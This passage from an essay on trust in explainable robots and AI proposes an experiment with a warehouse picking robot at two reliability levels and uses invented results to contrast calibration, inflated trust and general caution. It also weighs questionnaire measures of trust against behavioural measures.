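Participants also never chose between following the system and seeking another opinion. The results are therefore evidence about whether people know how accurate the system is, but not about whether they would rely on it at the right times.

### A design for testing a robot's explanations

*Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (Miller, 2022) sets out four requirements for experiments on explanations. People must do a task with measurable performance, risk losing something, and be able to choose whether to rely on the machine. The researcher must also vary the machine's trustworthiness, because a good explanation should lower people's trust in a machine that is worse than they think.

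The 2016 experiment with a simulated scout robot by Wang and colleagues comes close to meeting these requirements. It also shows why trust ratings alone can mislead. People rated their trust in the robot's ability from 1 to 7:

| Explanation | Trust in the faulty robot | Trust in the robot that was always right | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.31 | 6.39 | 2.08 |
| Confidence | 6.15 | 6.18 | 0.03 |
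| Sensor readings | 6.07 | 6.57 | 0.50 |

Without explanations, people clearly trusted the faulty robot less. When both robots reported their confidence, people trusted them almost equally, and the reports raised the share of correct decisions with the faulty robot from 72% to 92%. The near-equal trust looks like inflated trust in the faulty robot, but Wang and colleagues suggest that people trusted it more because its explanations made it more useful. *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words* (2023), which used a similar task and four types of explanation, also reports that better explanations went with better decisions when the robot was faulty.

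The 2016 study can't show whether people knew how often the faulty robot was wrong, because they weren't asked for a success rate in the trust questions. Each person also worked with only one robot, so the researchers couldn't see how any individual's trust changed with reliability.

An experiment with the picking robot could fill both gaps. The researcher would run the robot at two levels of reliability, such as 90% with a good suction cup and 60% with a worn one. The failures should be real, because a researcher who scripts them must also invent the robot's confidence before each one, and the result then depends on how good they made the explanations. Pagliarani and colleagues warn that cues meant to make a robot transparent must be calibrated too, so the researcher should first run a few hundred picks at each level with nobody stepping in, and check whether the robot's stated confidence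 is lower before its failures.

Each worker would use the robot at both levels, and half would start with the worn cup. A third of the workers would get real explanations, a third would get none, and a third would get explanations of the same length as the real ones that said nothing useful about the pick. If the uninformative explanations raised trust as much as the real ones, workers would be responding to getting an explanation rather than to its content.

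Before every pick, the worker would see the item and any explanation, estimate the chance of success, and then either accept the robot's pick or pack the item by hand. The robot would attempt every pick, so the researcher would also know whether the rejected ones succeeded. The worker's choice would determine only which result counted. Since giving an estimate may influence the choice, some workers should choose without giving estimates.

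The penalties should be set so that the best response differs between the two levels of reliability. Suppose that a failed pick loses ten points, packing by hand loses two, and workers always pack correctly. A worker should then accept a pick if its chance of success is above 80%. Someone who can't tell which picks are more likely to succeed should accept every pick by the 90% robot and none by the 60% robot. If packing by hand lost only half a point, the threshold would be 95%, and the same worker should reject every pick by both robots. A worker who ignored reliability could then get a perfect score by rejecting everything.

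Points have to matter to the workers, so the researcher would convert them into pay. Miller thinks small bonuses are enough to create some risk, but cautions against applying the results to high-stakes decisions.

The researcher should also choose the scores and the smallest improvement that would count as success before collecting data. Useful scores include the gap between estimated and actual reliability at each level, d-prime, and points lost. If a researcher tested five unrelated scores and the explanations had no effect, there would be a 23% chance that at least one showed a significant difference at the usual 5% level.

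The last block of picks could omit the explanations. Miller describes experiments in which people learn about a machine with the help of explanations, then decide whether to use it when the explanations are no longer shown. If the workers who had seen explanations still did better than the other groups in this block, they must have learned something about the robot. If the benefit disappeared, they had been depending on the explanations, which is fine as long as the explanations remain available and accurate.

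### Calibration, inflation and general caution

The same experiment could produce very different patterns. In these invented results, each worker sees 100 picks at each level of reliability, with 50 failures in total. Explanations might calibrate workers' expectations, inflate them, or make workers more cautious in general:

| Result | No explanations | Calibration | Inflation | General caution |
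|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average estimate for the 60% robot | 75% | 62% | 90% | 55% |
| Average estimate for the 90% robot | 80% | 88% | 95% | 60% |
| Failing picks that workers reject | 40% | 75% | 21% | 68% |
| Good picks that workers reject | 20% | 10% | 8% | 45% |
| D-prime | 0.6 | 2.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Points lost | 400 | 230 | 440 | 363 |

With calibration, workers' estimates move towards 60% and 90%, and they reject more failing picks and fewer good ones. Their average estimate for the two robots falls only from 77.5% to 75%. A researcher who compared only average trust might conclude that the explanations had no effect.

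Inflation raises the average estimate to 92.5%, and a researcher with the same trust data might report a success. Needless rejections also fall, which looks good if the researcher doesn't count the failures that workers let through.

General caution lowers both estimates and makes workers reject more picks of every kind. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* cites research with this pattern, in which an AI's hedged language made people less confident and less likely to accept its answers, but no more accurate.

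In the invented results, cautious workers lose fewer points than workers without explanations, even though they are no better at telling good picks from bad ones. They do better only because the penalty for packing by hand is small. If it were four points instead of two, cautious workers would lose 566 points and workers without explanations would lose 500. Better team performance is therefore not enough to show calibration.

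The researcher should also calculate d-prime separately for each robot. A worker who knows that one robot is worse and rejects more of its picks will get a positive d-prime for the combined data, even if they can't tell either robot's good picks from its bad ones.

Real results may not fit these patterns. Workers' estimates could improve, for example, while their decisions stay the same. *Who Should I Believe?* (2025) studied a healthcare robot that contradicts a person's memory, and found that many people were still likely to follow the robot when they suspected a malfunction. The paper calls this overtrust and found it whether the robot was more or less transparent. But people who suspect a fault and follow the robot anyway may have accurate beliefs and act against them. Asking them how likely they thought the robot was to be right would help separate overtrust from over-reliance.

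### Is self-report needed?

Pagliarani and colleagues recommend favouring behavioural evidence over attitudes and collecting it over repeated interactions. A worker's behaviour can cause or prevent an accident, whatever they say about the robot. Someone who writes "I don't trust this robot" on a questionnaire and then reaches under its moving arm is in as much danger as someone who trusts it and does the same.

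Research on AI decision aids gives some support to this view. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026), in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, reviewed six studies, none of which formally analysed calibration. Only one, by Klingbeil and colleagues, deliberately introduced AI errors and measured what people did next. In that study, reported trust fell modestly and reliance fell even less, so anyone who saw only the trust ratings would have overestimated the change in behaviour. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a larger survey, also found several studies in which questionnaires and behaviour disagreed.

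Other researchers argue that the disagreement is a reason to measure both. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) suggests that one reason studies conflict on whether transparency increases trust is that some measured an attitude and others measured behaviour. If so, replacing questionnaires with behavioural measures would leave the original question about trust unanswered.

Attitudes may also affect whether people adopt a machine and keep using it. Workers who have to use a robot during an experiment may avoid it once they have a choice. Fike and colleagues report that trust predicted adoption or continued use in several studies they reviewed, although intentions to use a system are weaker evidence than actual use. Miller considers reliance the better measure of calibrated trust, but wouldn't want an explanation to increase reliance on a machine that people still say they don't trust. Such people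 might be following the machine because of pressure or convenience, and might stop as soon as they could.

Attitudes can also help explain behaviour. If explanations make workers step in less often, the workers may trust the robot more, or they may be too busy reading to intervene. Miller describes an experiment in which Hussein and colleagues asked participants about their trust at intervals, so they could estimate how much of the effect of reliability on reliance went through trust. But Chancey and Handley propose that trust can play this role only if the person faces a clear choice and some risk. If workers must use the robot, a trust rating won't explain why they do.

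The two sides disagree less once the claim is specific. A researcher who claims only that workers step in at the right times doesn't need a trust questionnaire, but to claim that workers know how reliable the robot is, the researcher has to ask them or have them bet on its performance. A worker's estimate of how many picks will succeed is also a self-report, but unlike a rating of how much the worker trusts the robot, it can be checked against the number that do succeed.

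Few studies measure trust with both self-reports and behaviour. About 20% of the studies that Mehrotra and colleagues reviewed did so, as did 23.5% of the robot papers that de Souza and colleagues reviewed. Even these studies can't distinguish calibration from inflation unless they also include the robot's success rate.
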